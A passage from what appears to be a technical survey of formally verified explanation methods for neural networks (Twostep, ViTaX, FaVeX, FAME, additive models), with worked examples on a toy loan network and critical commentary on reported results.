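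A second version, Twostep, first gives each feature only a fraction of the range it could have, then tries to widen each range again in turn. If the fraction is one half, the first round extends feature 1's range down to 0.75 and feature 2's down to 0.875. The second round extends feature 1's range to 0.625 and leaves feature 2's unchanged. The widths of the two ranges add up to 0.5 with either method, but the Twostep explanation covers about 4.7% of all combinations of x1 and x2, while the Onestep explanation covers only a line.

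Rocha Filho and colleagues tested both on 12 tabular datasets. Each network had one hidden layer with as many neurons as the dataset had features. For some of these datasets, the table gives the average number of samples whose values fall inside an explanation's ranges and the average time per explanation. Twostep used a quarter of each range in its first round.

| Dataset (features, samples) | Samples covered, Onestep | Samples covered, Twostep | Seconds, Onestep | Seconds, Twostep |
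|---|---|---|---|---|
| blood donation (4, 748) | 149.6 | 157.8 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| banknotes (4, 1,372) | 25.2 | 33.3 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| diabetes (8, 768) | 7.4 | 8.9 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| glass (9, 214) | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| wine (13, 178) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| ionosphere (34, 351) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.94 | 4.02 |

According to the paper's summary, Twostep covers up to 72.6% more instances. That figure comes from the glass data, where the average number of samples covered by an explanation rose from 1.46 to 2.52. On the five datasets with 13 or more features, an explanation covered about one sample with either method, usually only the one it explained, because even fairly wide ranges exclude nearly all other samples when many features must match. Rocha Filho and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that a different minimal explanation with fewer features might cover more. They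 did not run the 2023 method, so the gain over it is inferred from step sizes and has not been measured.

Ranges take little compute to find on networks of this size, and they make a rule about a loan or a patient much more useful when the rule has few conditions. They don't help with an explanation made of hundreds of pixels, which would still include every pixel, with a lower and upper bound added for each.

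### Asking about one particular class

*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) lets the user choose which alternative class an explanation must rule out, since reading a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit, for example, is far more dangerous than reading it as a no-passing sign. An ordinary query searches for an input on which any rival class wins, while the targeted query searches only for one on which the chosen class t catches up with the original class. A set of features that is sufficient against all rivals is also sufficient against t, so the smallest targeted explanation is never larger than the smallest ordinary one. Targeting also saves time if the verifier needs a separate call for each rival.

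ViTaX, a program by Wang and colleagues, returns a set A of features that can all change by up to ε, with every other feature fixed, without the network switching to class t. This set is not a sufficient explanation. The pixels highlighted in a ViTaX picture are the ones that can change, whereas VeriX highlights the pixels that stay fixed. Wang and colleagues describe the result as an "even if" statement, because the network does not switch to t even if the highlighted pixels change.

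ViTaX uses the gradient to rank the features by how strongly the output for t responds to each, from most to least sensitive. It then runs a single binary search, which takes about 10 queries for 784 pixels, to find the largest number of top-ranked features that can safely vary together.

The loan network has only two classes, so specifying the alternative makes no difference, but the example shows how A relates to the earlier explanations. For (1, 1, 1) and ε = 0.75, all three gradients have the same size, so any order is possible. With the order 1, 2, 3, features 1 and 2 can vary together without changing the decision, but all three can't. A is therefore {1,2}, and the remaining feature, 3, is sufficient within that distance. With the order 3, 1, 2, A is {3}, leaving {1,2}.

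Wang and colleagues ran ViTaX and VeriX on 100 correctly classified images from each of two datasets. On MNIST, ViTaX took 12 seconds per image and highlighted 121 pixels, while VeriX took 700 seconds and highlighted 472. On traffic signs, ViTaX took 47 seconds and highlighted 31 pixels, while VeriX took 1,536 seconds and highlighted 765. However, ViTaX addresses a narrower question than VeriX.

The sizes are not comparable. An MNIST set A of 121 pixels leaves 663 fixed, more than the 472 that VeriX fixes to guard against every other class. A smaller A is not clearly better either. The set shrinks when the network is more fragile, and it is empty if changing the most sensitive pixel alone loses the guarantee. It can also shrink because the verifier is imprecise. On a smaller MNIST network, an exact method certified 130 pixels and an approximate one 111, and the lower number is counted as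 better in the paper.

ViTaX did better than VeriX on one of two other measures and worse on the other. Fidelity is the rise in the target class's score under the worst change to the highlighted pixels, with a penalty when other classes score higher. ViTaX reached 0.56 on MNIST and 0.78 on traffic signs, against 0.16 and 0.10 for VeriX, but ViTaX picks pixels by the gradient of that score, so the test favours it. Wang and colleagues also ran a test that kept the highlighted pixels and replaced the rest with parts of images from the target class. The share of trials in which the traffic-sign network did not switch to the target class was 70% for ViTaX and 93% for VeriX.

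Wang and colleagues say in places that the original classification persists, but in their experiments they verified only that class t does not overtake the original class. A third class could still win, which they list as a limitation. The check is conservative because it requires the lowest possible output of the original class to exceed the highest possible output of t, even if no single input produces both.

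For larger networks, including one with 693,802 parameters, ViTaX used a different verification method, CP-Star, and took about a minute per image. The paper cites a work on probabilistic robustness analysis as the source of CP-Star, so these results are probably not proofs in the strict sense used elsewhere in the field.

Some of the pictures are easy to interpret. For a sign with an arrow pointing straight ahead, the highlighted pixels lie on the right of the shaft when the alternative is "turn right" and on the left when it is "turn left". No one has tested whether such pictures help engineers, and Wang and colleagues call for studies with domain experts.

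### Guaranteeing confidence as well as the class

An explanation can also guarantee more than an unchanged class. Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, propose explanations for boosted trees that guarantee a model score above a chosen threshold. In the loan network, the applicant has y = 1.5, but {3} guarantees only y ≥ 0.5. Guaranteeing y ≥ 1 would need all three features. On a spam dataset with 57 features, the explained "yes" decisions had an average confidence of 0.92, but ordinary explanations guaranteed only 0.52. Raising the guarantee to 0.89 lengthened the average explanation from 13 features to 19.

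## Reduced networks and undecided queries, 2025–2026

To prove that an explanation is subset-minimal, a verifier has to find a counterexample for every feature the explanation keeps, and on large networks it usually fails. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* reports that researchers had computed provably minimal explanations only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs. The collision-avoidance networks are a partial exception, with 300 ReLUs but only five input features. For larger image networks, researchers had to settle for explanations that were sufficient but perhaps much longer than necessary.

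The verifier's work can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs, so researchers stop any query still running after a fixed time, such as 60 seconds. A query that reaches the limit is undecided, because the verifier has found neither a proof nor a counterexample.

### How an undecided query lengthens an explanation

Many verifiers avoid splitting a ReLU into cases by bounding it with straight lines. In the loan network, h = max(0, t) with t = x1 + x2 − 1, and both h ≥ 0 and h ≥ t are valid lower bounds. Under a common rule, the verifier uses h ≥ t if t can rise further above 0 than it can fall below 0, and h ≥ 0 otherwise.

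Suppose a verifier follows this rule and has no time to split cases. We explain the approval of (1, 1, 1), let each free feature fall by at most 0.9, and try the features in the order 1, 2, 3. Freeing feature 1 alone keeps t above 0, and the verifier proves approval. Freeing feature 2 as well lets t range from −0.8 to 1, so the rule picks h ≥ t. The lower bound on y is then x1 + x2 + x3 − 1.5, which can fall to −0.3, so the verifier can't prove approval. It can't find a counterexample either, because the true h is never below 0 and y is therefore at least 0.5. The query is undecided, so the program keeps feature 2. It also keeps feature 3, because freeing it along with feature 1 allows the counterexample (0.1, 1, 0.1).

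The result is {2,3}, although {3} is sufficient. The guarantee still holds, but feature 2 is included only because the verifier failed. The explanation lists both features in the same way, so the user can't tell this from reading it.

### Explaining a smaller network first

One response is to make the queries easier. The method that Bassan and colleagues compared with Anchors in 2025 first explains a reduced version of the network. To shrink a layer, the program computes the range of values that each neuron can reach over all the inputs in the query. It then deletes a group of neurons and adds a range to the next layer's inputs that covers everything the deleted neurons could have contributed. Good candidates are neurons that behave alike, such as sigmoid neurons stuck close to 1. (A sigmoid is a smooth alternative to the ReLU, with outputs between 0 and 1.)

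For each input, the reduced network outputs a range for every class instead of a single number. A set of features is sufficient for the reduced network if the lowest value for the original class is always at least as high as the highest value for any other class. The set is then also sufficient for the original network, because the original network's outputs always lie inside these ranges.

The reverse doesn't hold, because ranges don't record how the neurons' values are related. If two neurons always have equal values between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but subtracting one range from the other gives a range from −1 to 1. The reduced network may therefore seem to allow a change of decision that the original network can't make.

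Bassan and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that assigns the input (0, 1, 1) to class 2. If features 2 and 3 are fixed and the three hidden neurons merged into one, class 1 scores between 12 and 28 and class 2 between 31 and 59. The ranges don't overlap, so {2,3} is sufficient for both networks. If only feature 3 is fixed, the ranges become 4 to 28 and 17 to 59. They overlap, so feature 2 has to stay in the reduced network's explanation, although {3} is sufficient for the original network. Merging only two of the three neurons gives 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which is precise enough to free feature 2. (The example merges neurons by a simplified rule that is not valid for every network.)

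The full program goes through the features one at a time:

1. Build a reduced network for the query that frees the next feature. The first one has 10% of the original neurons.
2. If the reduced network proves that the decision can't change, free the feature.
3. Otherwise, take the input on which the reduced network failed and run the original network on it. If the decision changes, the counterexample is real, and the feature has to stay.
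4. If the decision doesn't change, restore another 10% of the neurons and try again, up to the full network.

Queries get harder as more features become free, so the program doesn't return to a smaller network once it has needed a larger one. Bassan and colleagues prove that the program finds the same subset-minimal explanation as the one-pass procedure with the same feature order. The proof assumes an exact answer on the full network. In their experiments, the verifier CORA only computed a set containing all possible outputs, so a feature could stay in the explanation without a counterexample showing it was necessary, as feature 2 did in {2,3}. Their explanations are provably sufficient, but the claim that they are minimal doesn't guarantee that every feature is necessary.

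The method was faster than the one-pass procedure on the original network when both ran to completion, as the comparison with Anchors showed. The next table shows the average explanation size when both had to stop at a time limit, and how much faster queries run on a small network.

| Images | Time limit | Pixels kept, original network | Pixels kept, reduced networks | Seconds per query, 10% of neurons | Seconds per query, 90% of neurons |
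|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 s | 409 | 204 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 s | 449 | 308 | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| GTSRB | 10,000 s | 502 | 231 | 1.89 | 15.68 |

On MNIST, using reduced networks of several sizes in turn gave smaller explanations than using any single size tested. Within the same 100 seconds, a network with 10% of the neurons left 507 pixels in the explanation because its bounds were too loose, and one with 90% left 373 because it was slow. The best single size, 50%, left 286.

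Bassan and colleagues say the benefit is much greater in larger networks with more nonlinear neurons. On a text benchmark with very few such neurons, the method saved almost no time (0.66 seconds against 0.71). But it saved 29%, 25% and 29% on three CIFAR-10 networks of increasing size, so the saving didn't grow with size there. They also report 36 seconds per explanation on the convolutional runway network, where VeriX took 8,815 seconds. Much of that difference may come from the verifiers, since VeriX used Marabou, a complete verifier.

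Because every intermediate explanation is sufficient, a user can stop at any point. Bassan and colleagues also suggest that the network size at which each pixel became free offers insight into the decision. In one traffic sign, the pixels of the red border were free at the smallest network size, which they take to mean that the border was not very important. That reading is risky because the network size at which a pixel becomes free partly reflects the order in which the program tries pixels. It tries the least sensitive ones first, while the network is smallest and the queries are easiest.

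### Keeping undecided features apart

The second response is to let some queries stay undecided and change what the program does with them. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* divides the features into invariants, which the verifier proves safe to free; counterfactuals, for which it finds a counterexample; and unknowns, for which it reaches no answer. The explanation consists of the counterfactuals and the unknowns, which a user can look at separately.

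The main change is that an undecided feature is still allowed to vary in later queries, whereas the usual procedure fixes it at its original value. This is done only to give the verifier a better chance of finding counterexamples for the remaining features. The program does not count the undecided feature as proved safe to free.

To see why this helps, suppose there are 20 features and the network's margin for its decision is 10. Each freed feature lowers the true margin by 1 but lowers the verifier's loose bound by 2. The verifier can prove that four features are safe to free, which leaves a bound of 2. Freeing a fifth brings the bound to 0, so the verifier can't prove the decision holds, but the true margin is still 5, so there is no counterexample.

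The usual procedure now fixes the fifth feature and tests the sixth together with the same four. The sixth is also undecided, and so are the rest, which leaves all 16 remaining features undecided. If the undecided features stay free instead, the true margin keeps falling. The fifth to ninth features are still undecided, but the tenth brings the margin to 0 and gives a real counterexample, as does every feature after it. The result is 4 invariants, 5 unknowns and 11 counterfactuals, and those 11 are exactly the explanation a perfect verifier would have found.

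The same happens in the loan network with the weak verifier. The verifier returns unknown for feature 2, which stays free, and feature 3 then has the counterexample (0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Feature 3 is the only counterfactual and is sufficient by itself, but the program can't prove that it is, so the guarantee covers only {2,3}.

The experiments used two networks trained with earlier methods for making networks provably robust. The larger, with about 230,000 ReLUs, came from research on such training, and the smaller had about 24,600. Each query had a 60-second time limit. The table gives averages over ten images for the smaller network and three for the larger.

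| ReLUs, images | Usual definition: pixels kept | With a counterexample | Minutes | New definition: pixels kept | With a counterexample | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,600, MNIST | 248 | 0 | 45 | 255 | 160 | 10 |
| 24,600, CIFAR-10 | 461 | 0 | 150 | 462 | 210 | 19 |
| 230,000, MNIST | 452 | 0 | 239 | 457 | 207 | 74 |
| 230,000, CIFAR-10 | 731 | 0 | 425 | 733 | 467 | 109 |

With the usual definition, the verifier found no counterexamples on any of these networks, even after seven hours per photograph, so every pixel in those explanations is there because a query was undecided. With the new definition, the explanations were less than 3% longer and the program found hundreds of counterexamples. It was four to eight times faster on the smaller network and three to four times faster on the larger, since a query ends as soon as the verifier finds a counterexample.

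The counterfactuals are harder to interpret than the paper suggests. In its worked example, a small network classifies a medical record with nine features. The usual procedure proves that features 1 to 5 and 8 can vary together, which gives the explanation {6,7,9}. The new procedure treats feature 7 as unknown and lets it vary, which produces a counterexample for feature 8. The explanation becomes {6,7,8,9}. The paper then ranks feature 8 above feature 7 in importance, although {6,7,9} is provably sufficient.

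This also conflicts with the paper's formal definition, which requires that the verifier can't add any other feature to the invariants. Here it can add feature 8. Retesting the counterfactuals at the end with only the invariants free would remove such features, but on a large network it could bring back the timeouts that the method avoids.

The split between counterfactuals and unknowns also depends on how thoroughly the program searches for counterexamples. On the MNIST network with 230,000 ReLUs, a better search raised the number of counterfactuals from 151 to 196 for the same images, so an unknown pixel may matter just as much as a counterfactual one.

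### Using one query to speed up the next

The paper's algorithm, FaVeX, also spends less time on each explanation. It starts with the recursive halving of VeriX+ but gives each query on a batch only a tenth of the usual time. Once a query on a single feature fails, FaVeX stops halving and tests the remaining features one by one. If the ranking is good, most of the features that can be freed come before this first failure, so further halving would mainly add failed queries on ever smaller batches.

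FaVeX also saves work by reusing the verifier's case splits. Suppose the verifier settled the last query by splitting it into two cases, one where a neuron is active and one where it is inactive, and then splitting the inactive case on another neuron. The next query usually frees only one more feature. FaVeX starts it from the same three cases and recomputes their bounds, instead of working out again which neurons to split. This is valid because the three cases cover all possible neuron states, whichever features are free. If there are too many stored cases, FaVeX discards them and starts afresh.

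The third saving is a restricted attack. An attack searches for a counterexample by following the gradient towards a change of decision. This is fast, but a failed attack does not prove that no counterexample exists. FaVeX first tries an ordinary attack on all the free features. If this fails, it fixes the features that were already free at the values where the last attack came closest to changing the decision, and varies only the new feature, from 128 starting points. Bassan and Katz's local-singleton search uses the same idea, but it starts from a counterexample and uses the verifier to search near it.

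The table compares FaVeX with the two earlier procedures on small, fully connected networks. All three used the same verifier and feature order, so the explanations were equally long. The times are averages over 100 images.

| ReLUs, images | Pixels kept | One feature at a time | Recursive halving | FaVeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, MNIST | 71 | 183 s | 65 s | 21 s |
| 20, GTSRB | 352 | 518 s | 345 s | 26 s |
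| 100, MNIST | 83 | 243 s | 146 s | 48 s |
| 100, GTSRB | 287 | 688 s | 477 s | 30 s |
| 100, CIFAR-10 | 204 | 468 s | 198 s | 14 s |

FaVeX was 3 to 16 times as fast as recursive halving. The restricted attack contributed most to the speedup. On traffic signs with the 100-ReLU network, reusing case splits cut the time from 477 to 275 seconds, adding the attack cut it to 55, and switching to single features cut it to 30.

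The gains were much smaller on the two large networks. On MNIST, FaVeX took 40% and 44% less time than the faster of the two earlier procedures. (The paper reports these as speed increases of 67% and 79%.) On CIFAR-10, it took 11% less time on the smaller network and 5% less on the larger. Reusing case splits didn't help on either, probably because, as the paper also suggests, a split that is useful for one query is rarely useful for the next when there are so many neurons. The paper concludes that explanations still take on the order of an hour per image on networks that are small by the standards of many real applications.

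### Giving each feature a cost

Both responses so far test whether a feature or batch can be freed and use only the verifier's answer. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, also use the linear bounds behind the answer. A verifier called CROWN computes these bounds by passing straight lines through the network, as we did with h. For each rival class i, it produces a linear function that is never lower than the rival's lead over the original class:

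output_i(x) − output_c(x) ≤ w_i1·x_1 + … + w_in·x_n + b_i

At the original input v, the right-hand side is normally negative. Its distance below 0 is the budget B_i for that rival. Letting feature j vary can raise the right-hand side by at most

cost_ij = the largest value of w_ij·(x_j − v_j) over the allowed x_j.

A set A of features can be freed together if, for every rival i, the costs of its features sum to at most B_i. Computing the bounds once can therefore certify hundreds of features, without using a traversal order to choose them.

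The loan network has one rival class, refusal, so there is one budget. The table shows the two possible lines for h when the features can take any value between 0 and 1.

| Line used for h | Lower bound on y | Budget at (1, 1, 1) | Costs of features 1, 2, 3 | Sets it certifies as safe to free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h ≥ 0 | x3 − 0.5 | 0.5 | 0, 0, 1 | {1}, {2}, {1,2} |
| h ≥ x1 + x2 − 1 | x1 + x2 + x3 − 1.5 | 1.5 | 1, 1, 1 | {1}, {2}, {3} |

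With the first line, freeing features 1 and 2 uses none of the budget, so the explanation is {3}. With the second, any single feature can be freed within the budget, but no pair can.

Rejecting the pair of features 1 and 3 is correct because the network refuses the applicant (0, 1, 0). Adding the costs keeps the program from freeing two features together when each is safe to free only on its own. For features 1 and 2, the second line is stricter than necessary, since freeing both is safe.

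Every line h ≥ a·(x1 + x2 − 1) with a between 0 and 1 is also valid. Freeing {1,2} requires a below 0.5, and freeing {3} requires a above 0.5, so the choice of a can decide which of the two minimal explanations the user gets. α-CROWN, a version of CROWN that needs more computation, searches for a good value of a. Boumazouza and colleagues expect it to improve their results on deep networks.

### Filling the budget

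Choosing as many features as possible without exceeding the limits is a knapsack problem. With one competing class, it is optimal to take the features with the smallest weights first, as for a linear classifier. With several competing classes, each feature has several weights and the problem is NP-hard. Boumazouza and colleagues use a greedy rule that divides each weight by the corresponding limit and picks the feature whose largest ratio is smallest.

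In their example, the budgets for two rivals are 10 and 20, and freeing the three features would use (2, 8), (7, 4) and (3, 3) of them, respectively. The features' largest shares of either budget are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3, so the program frees the third feature and then the first, using 5 of the first budget and 11 of the second. Freeing the second feature would bring the first total to 12, which is over budget, so that feature stays in the explanation. In the experiments, this rule was 9 to 12 times as fast as an exact MILP solver in a single round, and its explanations were at most about 9 pixels longer on average.

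The bounds get looser as more features vary, and on a large region the budget can be negative before the program has freed anything. Earlier methods avoid this by fixing all features that come later in the traversal order. FAME instead lets any features vary, but at most m at once, and frees at most m in that step. It tries every m, keeps the largest set that fits the budget, recomputes the bounds with those features free, and repeats until it can free no more. It then tests the remaining features individually with CROWN.

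The paper presents this as the first formal method that needs no traversal order. The main stage doesn't use one, but the individual tests at the end do, and the program also has to choose between sets of equal size. In the loan network with the second line, the program can free only one feature in the first round. If it picks feature 3, it ends with {1,2}.

### Minimal for one verifier

Boumazouza and colleagues call the result an abstract minimal explanation. It is minimal relative to a particular verifier, meaning that if any feature is removed, that verifier can no longer prove the explanation sufficient, even if no counterexample exists. The loan explanation {2,3} is minimal relative to the weak verifier, although feature 2 is superfluous. A better verifier, or the same one with more time, may therefore shorten such an explanation.

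Testing one feature at a time also proves less with a weak verifier, because monotonicity can fail when the bounds are loose. The weak verifier couldn't prove that features 1 and 2 could both fall by 0.9. But if they could fall to −0.5, t could fall to −2, the rule would switch to h ≥ 0, and the proof would succeed despite the larger range. For the same reason, a group of features might pass together after each has failed alone. Unless the program solves every knapsack exactly, Boumazouza and colleagues prove only that no single feature is left to free.

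FAME can follow this with an exact phase, in which attacks identify features that have to stay and VeriX+ with Marabou tests the others. The reduction in length during this phase measures how much longer the loose bounds had made the explanation.

### FAME against VeriX+

Boumazouza and colleagues used the small MNIST and traffic-sign networks from the VeriX+ experiments. The table gives average pixels per explanation and average time.

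| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME without the exact phase | FAME with the exact phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280.16 px, 13.87 s | 225.14 px, 8.78 s | 224.41 px, 13.72 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 159.78 px, 56.72 s | 122.09 px, 5.60 s | 113.53 px, 33.75 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313.42 px, 56.18 s | 332.74 px, 5.26 s | 332.66 px, 9.26 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338.28 px, 185.03 s | 322.42 px, 7.42 s | 322.42 px, 138.12 s |

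FAME produced smaller explanations than VeriX+ on three of the four networks, though Boumazouza and colleagues write that it does so consistently. On the fully connected traffic-sign network, its explanations were 19 pixels larger on average, but it took a sixth of the time.

The MNIST comparison also depends on a baseline that is hard to reconcile with earlier results. Wu and colleagues reported that VeriX+ explanations averaged about 180 and 101 pixels on what appear to be the same two networks, with the same 5% changes. FAME's averages of 224 and 114 pixels would be higher. The two teams may have averaged over different images, but whether FAME's explanations are shorter on MNIST is uncertain until someone runs both programs on the same ones. Without the exact phase, FAME is much faster on three of the four networks.

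The exact phase shortened the explanations by less than one pixel on three networks and by 8.6 pixels on the fourth, so loose bounds added few pixels on networks this small. The paper gives much larger distances from minimality for the two MNIST networks, 44 and 104 pixels, but these seem to count the pixels that the attacks left for VeriX+ to test, most of which turned out to be necessary.

In the same experiment, a single round of FAME left 243 pixels on the fully connected traffic-sign network, while the repeated version left 333. Each further round can only free more pixels, so the two figures can't come from the same settings, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

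FAME also ran on ResNet-2B, a network for CIFAR-10 photographs with five convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and connections that skip some layers. VeriX+ with Marabou ran out of time or memory on this network. When pixel values could change by up to 2/255, a single round of FAME freed only about 5 of the 1,024 pixels because the initial bounds were too loose. Repeated rounds freed 476 and took 32 minutes per image on a large GPU. Boumazouza and colleagues believe these are the first formal explanations for a network of this kind.

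For the complete program, however, the paper reports an average of only 241 freed pixels. This conflicts with the 476 from the repeated rounds, because the last stage can only free more pixels, and again the paper gives no reason. An average explanation therefore contains about 550 or about 780 of the 1,024 pixels, depending on which figure is correct. Nobody knows how many of those pixels an exact verifier would remove.

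## Networks whose structure makes explanation cheaper, 2025–2026

FAME and the other recent methods take a network as given and look for a better way to search it. We can also choose a kind of network that is easy to explain from the start. One such kind is the neural additive model, which gives each feature its own small network and adds up the outputs:

F(x) = b + f_1(x_1) + … + f_n(x_n)

For a yes-or-no decision, the model answers "yes" if the total is 0 or more. Each f_i depends on a single feature, so we can plot it as a curve showing how much each value of that feature adds to or subtracts from the total. Researchers mostly test these models on tabular data, such as credit or medical records.

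### Why the smallest explanation becomes easy

Suppose the model answers "yes" to the input v. Freeing feature i can lower the total by at most

drop_i = f_i(v_i) − (the lowest value of f_i over the allowed x_i).

No two of the small networks share a feature, so if each feature varies independently, as in a box around the input, all the worst cases can occur in the same input and the drops add up. We can therefore free a set of features exactly when their drops total no more than the margin F(v).

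Suppose the margin is 4 and five features have drops of 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0.5. Freeing the smallest drops first frees three features and uses 2.5 of the margin. Freeing the feature with a drop of 2 as well would bring the total to 4.5, so two features stay fixed. Starting with the largest drop instead frees the features with drops of 3 and 1, which use up the whole margin, so three features stay fixed. Both explanations are subset-minimal, but only the one with two features is a smallest explanation.

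Freeing the features with the smallest drops first always gives a shortest sufficient explanation, because repeated swaps can turn any other sufficient explanation into this one without making it longer. If a sufficient explanation fixes a feature with a small drop and frees one with a larger drop, swapping the two reduces the total drop, so the explanation stays sufficient and keeps the same number of features.

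Linear classifiers use this rule, and their drops follow directly from the weights. In an additive model, each f_i is a curve with many bends, so finding its lowest point requires a verifier.

### Ranking the features with a verifier

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) turned this into an algorithm. For each feature, the verifier first computes a range that must contain the lowest value of f_i. The program then repeatedly halves the range, using the verifier to check whether f_i can fall below the midpoint. It stops when the ranges for different features no longer overlap, since only the order of the drops matters. The queries for different features can run in parallel, and each involves only one small network. Nearly equal drops take more halvings to separate, but in practice three queries per feature were often enough.

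Once the features are in order, a binary search finds how many of them the program can free. One search is enough because if the next-smallest drop exceeds what is left of the margin, so do all the larger ones. For 23 features, the search takes about five queries on the full model. On an ordinary network, it would have to restart after every kept feature, because later features could still be freed.

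Bassan and colleagues compared the algorithm with the one-pass procedure, using the verifier α-β-CROWN for both. Each feature's network had hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 neurons, so the model for 30 features had 4,800 hidden neurons. The table gives the average number of features per explanation and the average time, over 50 inputs per dataset.

| Dataset (features) | New algorithm | One-pass, fixed order | One-pass, least sensitive first |
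|---|---|---|---|
| breast cancer (30) | 4.00, 36 s | 16.58, 635 s | 16.27, 637 s |
| credit (20) | 3.76, 133 s | 12.42, 474 s | 3.82, 408 s |
| HELOC, creditworthiness (23) | 5.59, 318 s | 15.60, 146 s | 9.45, 250 s |

The new explanations were never longer on average, as the theory requires, but the algorithm was the slowest of the three on HELOC. On the credit data, explanations found with the sensitivity order were within 0.06 features of the smallest, so a good order can produce nearly minimum-size explanations for an additive model. The breast cancer figures probably overstate the gap in length, because the one-pass runs averaged slightly more than the 600-second limit, which suggests that most stopped early with features still untested.

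The guarantee covers changes of up to 0.5 in the normalised features, except on the breast cancer dataset, where it covers changes of only up to 0.01. Raising that limit to 0.5 increased the average size of the smallest breast cancer explanations from 4.00 to 9.76 features. The averages leave out inputs with trivial explanations, such as those that needed every feature.

People usually interpret additive models by plotting the curves from sampled points. To test whether sampling is reliable, Bassan and colleagues replaced each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This took 5 to 7 seconds, but the verifier confirmed only 31% of the explanations on the credit data and 25% on HELOC. They attribute the failures to dips in the curves between samples, but 1,000 points trace a curve finely enough that this seems unlikely to account for so many. The samples may instead have missed the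 worst combinations of many free features. In that case, adding up the lowest sampled value of each curve would do much better, though still without a proof.

If a feature has only a few possible values, a program can try them all without a verifier. This may partly explain why, according to *Additive Models Explained* (2025), the difficulty of explaining an additive model depends heavily on the range of inputs. The paper reports no such dependence for decision trees, tree ensembles or ordinary neural networks.

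### What interactions do to the problem

An additive model can't represent a rule such as "a high debt matters only if the income is low", because the rule needs a component with two inputs. Refaeli and colleagues therefore studied models that add up components with several features each. The order of such a model is the number of features in its largest component. They state that finding a smallest explanation is Σ₂ᵖ-hard even when the order is a fixed constant, the same difficulty as for a general ReLU network.

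A construction with components of at most three features shows where the difficulty comes from. The model has n pairs of binary features, all equal to 1 in the input we want to explain, and some further binary features. For each pair, one component subtracts a large amount if both members are 0. Every explanation must then fix at least one member of each pair. An explanation with only n features fixes exactly one, so finding it means making n either-or choices. The other components each add 1 if up to three features have certain values, and the model answers "yes" if at least one of these conditions holds. We must therefore find choices that guarantee a "yes" for every setting of the free features, which is again a "there is" followed by a "for all".

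The printed proof by Refaeli and colleagues also turns each condition into a component, but it has a gap. It starts from formulas in which each condition mentions at most a constant number of features and one condition mentions all of them. Such formulas have only a constant number of features, so explaining them can't be hard. The construction with pairs doesn't need a condition that mentions every feature, so the theorem itself appears to be true.

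### Merging components that overlap

The loan network is a small model of this kind, with one component for features 1 and 2 and another for feature 3. For the applicant (1, 1, 1), ranking the features one by one gives a tie, but freeing features 1 and 2 together lowers the margin no more than freeing either alone. If we group them, the drops add up again, because the group shares no feature with the other component. Freeing the group and freeing feature 3 each lower the margin of 1.5 by 1, so we can free only one of them. Freeing the group leaves the smallest explanation, {3}.

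Refaeli and colleagues do the same for larger models. Their program groups features that share a component, either directly or through a chain of other features. A verifier bounds the drop for every subset of each group's features, and a MILP solver then picks the smallest explanation whose total drop fits the margin. The solver runs once with the upper bounds on the drops and once with the lower bounds. If the two answers have the same size, that size is optimal. If not, the program tightens the bounds and tries again.

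A group of 4 features has 15 non-empty subsets, but a group of 20 has over a million, so the groups have to stay small. Limiting the number of features in each component doesn't guarantee this. If feature 1 interacts with feature 2, feature 2 with feature 3, and so on, all the features end up in one group even though each component has only two.

For models whose components overlap too much, the program can bound the drop of each component separately, as if each had its own copy of every feature. Suppose that when a feature is freed, one component can fall by 5 only if the feature is 0, and another can fall by 5 only if it is 1. The program then counts a drop of 10, which no input can produce. The resulting explanations are always sufficient, but they may contain unnecessary features.

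The next table gives results for six of the nine tabular datasets tested, with components of at most two features, small groups and changes of up to 0.1. The sizes are numbers of features, converted from the reported percentages.

| Dataset (features) | Merged groups | One-pass, fixed order | One-pass, least sensitive first |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC (22) | 4.6, 710 s | 12.1, 2,991 s | 13.7, 3,216 s |
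| german credit (20) | 6.3, 216 s | 13.3, 3,064 s | 11.0, 1,620 s |
| adult (14) | 2.7, 867 s | 3.6, 1,070 s | 3.3, 1,090 s |
| compas (13) | 2.6, 40 s | 4.1, 1,334 s | 3.1, 168 s |
| heart disease (13) | 2.5, 183 s | 3.2, 921 s | 3.2, 1,445 s |
| California housing (8) | 1.3, 50 s | 1.4, 10 s | 1.3, 10 s |

The merged groups gave the shortest explanations on all nine datasets and were the fastest to compute on seven. The paper reports eight, but on the diabetes data the sensitivity order took 59 seconds and the merged groups took 69. On breast cancer and diabetes, explanations averaged less than one feature, so many decisions had an empty explanation.

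On models with a component for every pair of features, the version with separate copies was fastest on eight of the nine datasets but gave the shortest explanations on only four. In one example, it needed five features, including the type of chest pain and the resting ECG, to explain why the model predicted no heart disease for a patient, while the one-pass procedure needed eight. The method proves that no explanation with four features passes the stricter test with separate copies. Refaeli and colleagues say that no four-feature explanation exists, but the proof doesn't rule out a shorter ordinary one.

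Another test on the heart disease data removed the ball and let each free feature take any value in the range of the training data. The average explanation grew from 3.8 to 8.0 of the 13 features, and the method still solved 60 of 61 cases.

### Training a network to name its own reasons

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, kept ordinary architectures and changed the training. Their network has a second output that gives every feature a score between 0 and 1, and the features scoring at least 0.5 form the explanation. During training, each input goes through the network twice, the second time with only the features outside the explanation changed. The training penalises changed decisions, long explanations and classification errors.

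For images, the changes come from an attack that searches within 0.12 of each original value for an input that gets a different decision. The table gives the results on test images.

| Images, network | Pixels in explanation | Explanations that survived an attack | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.42% | 99.28% | +0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 12.99% | 90.43% | −1.96 |
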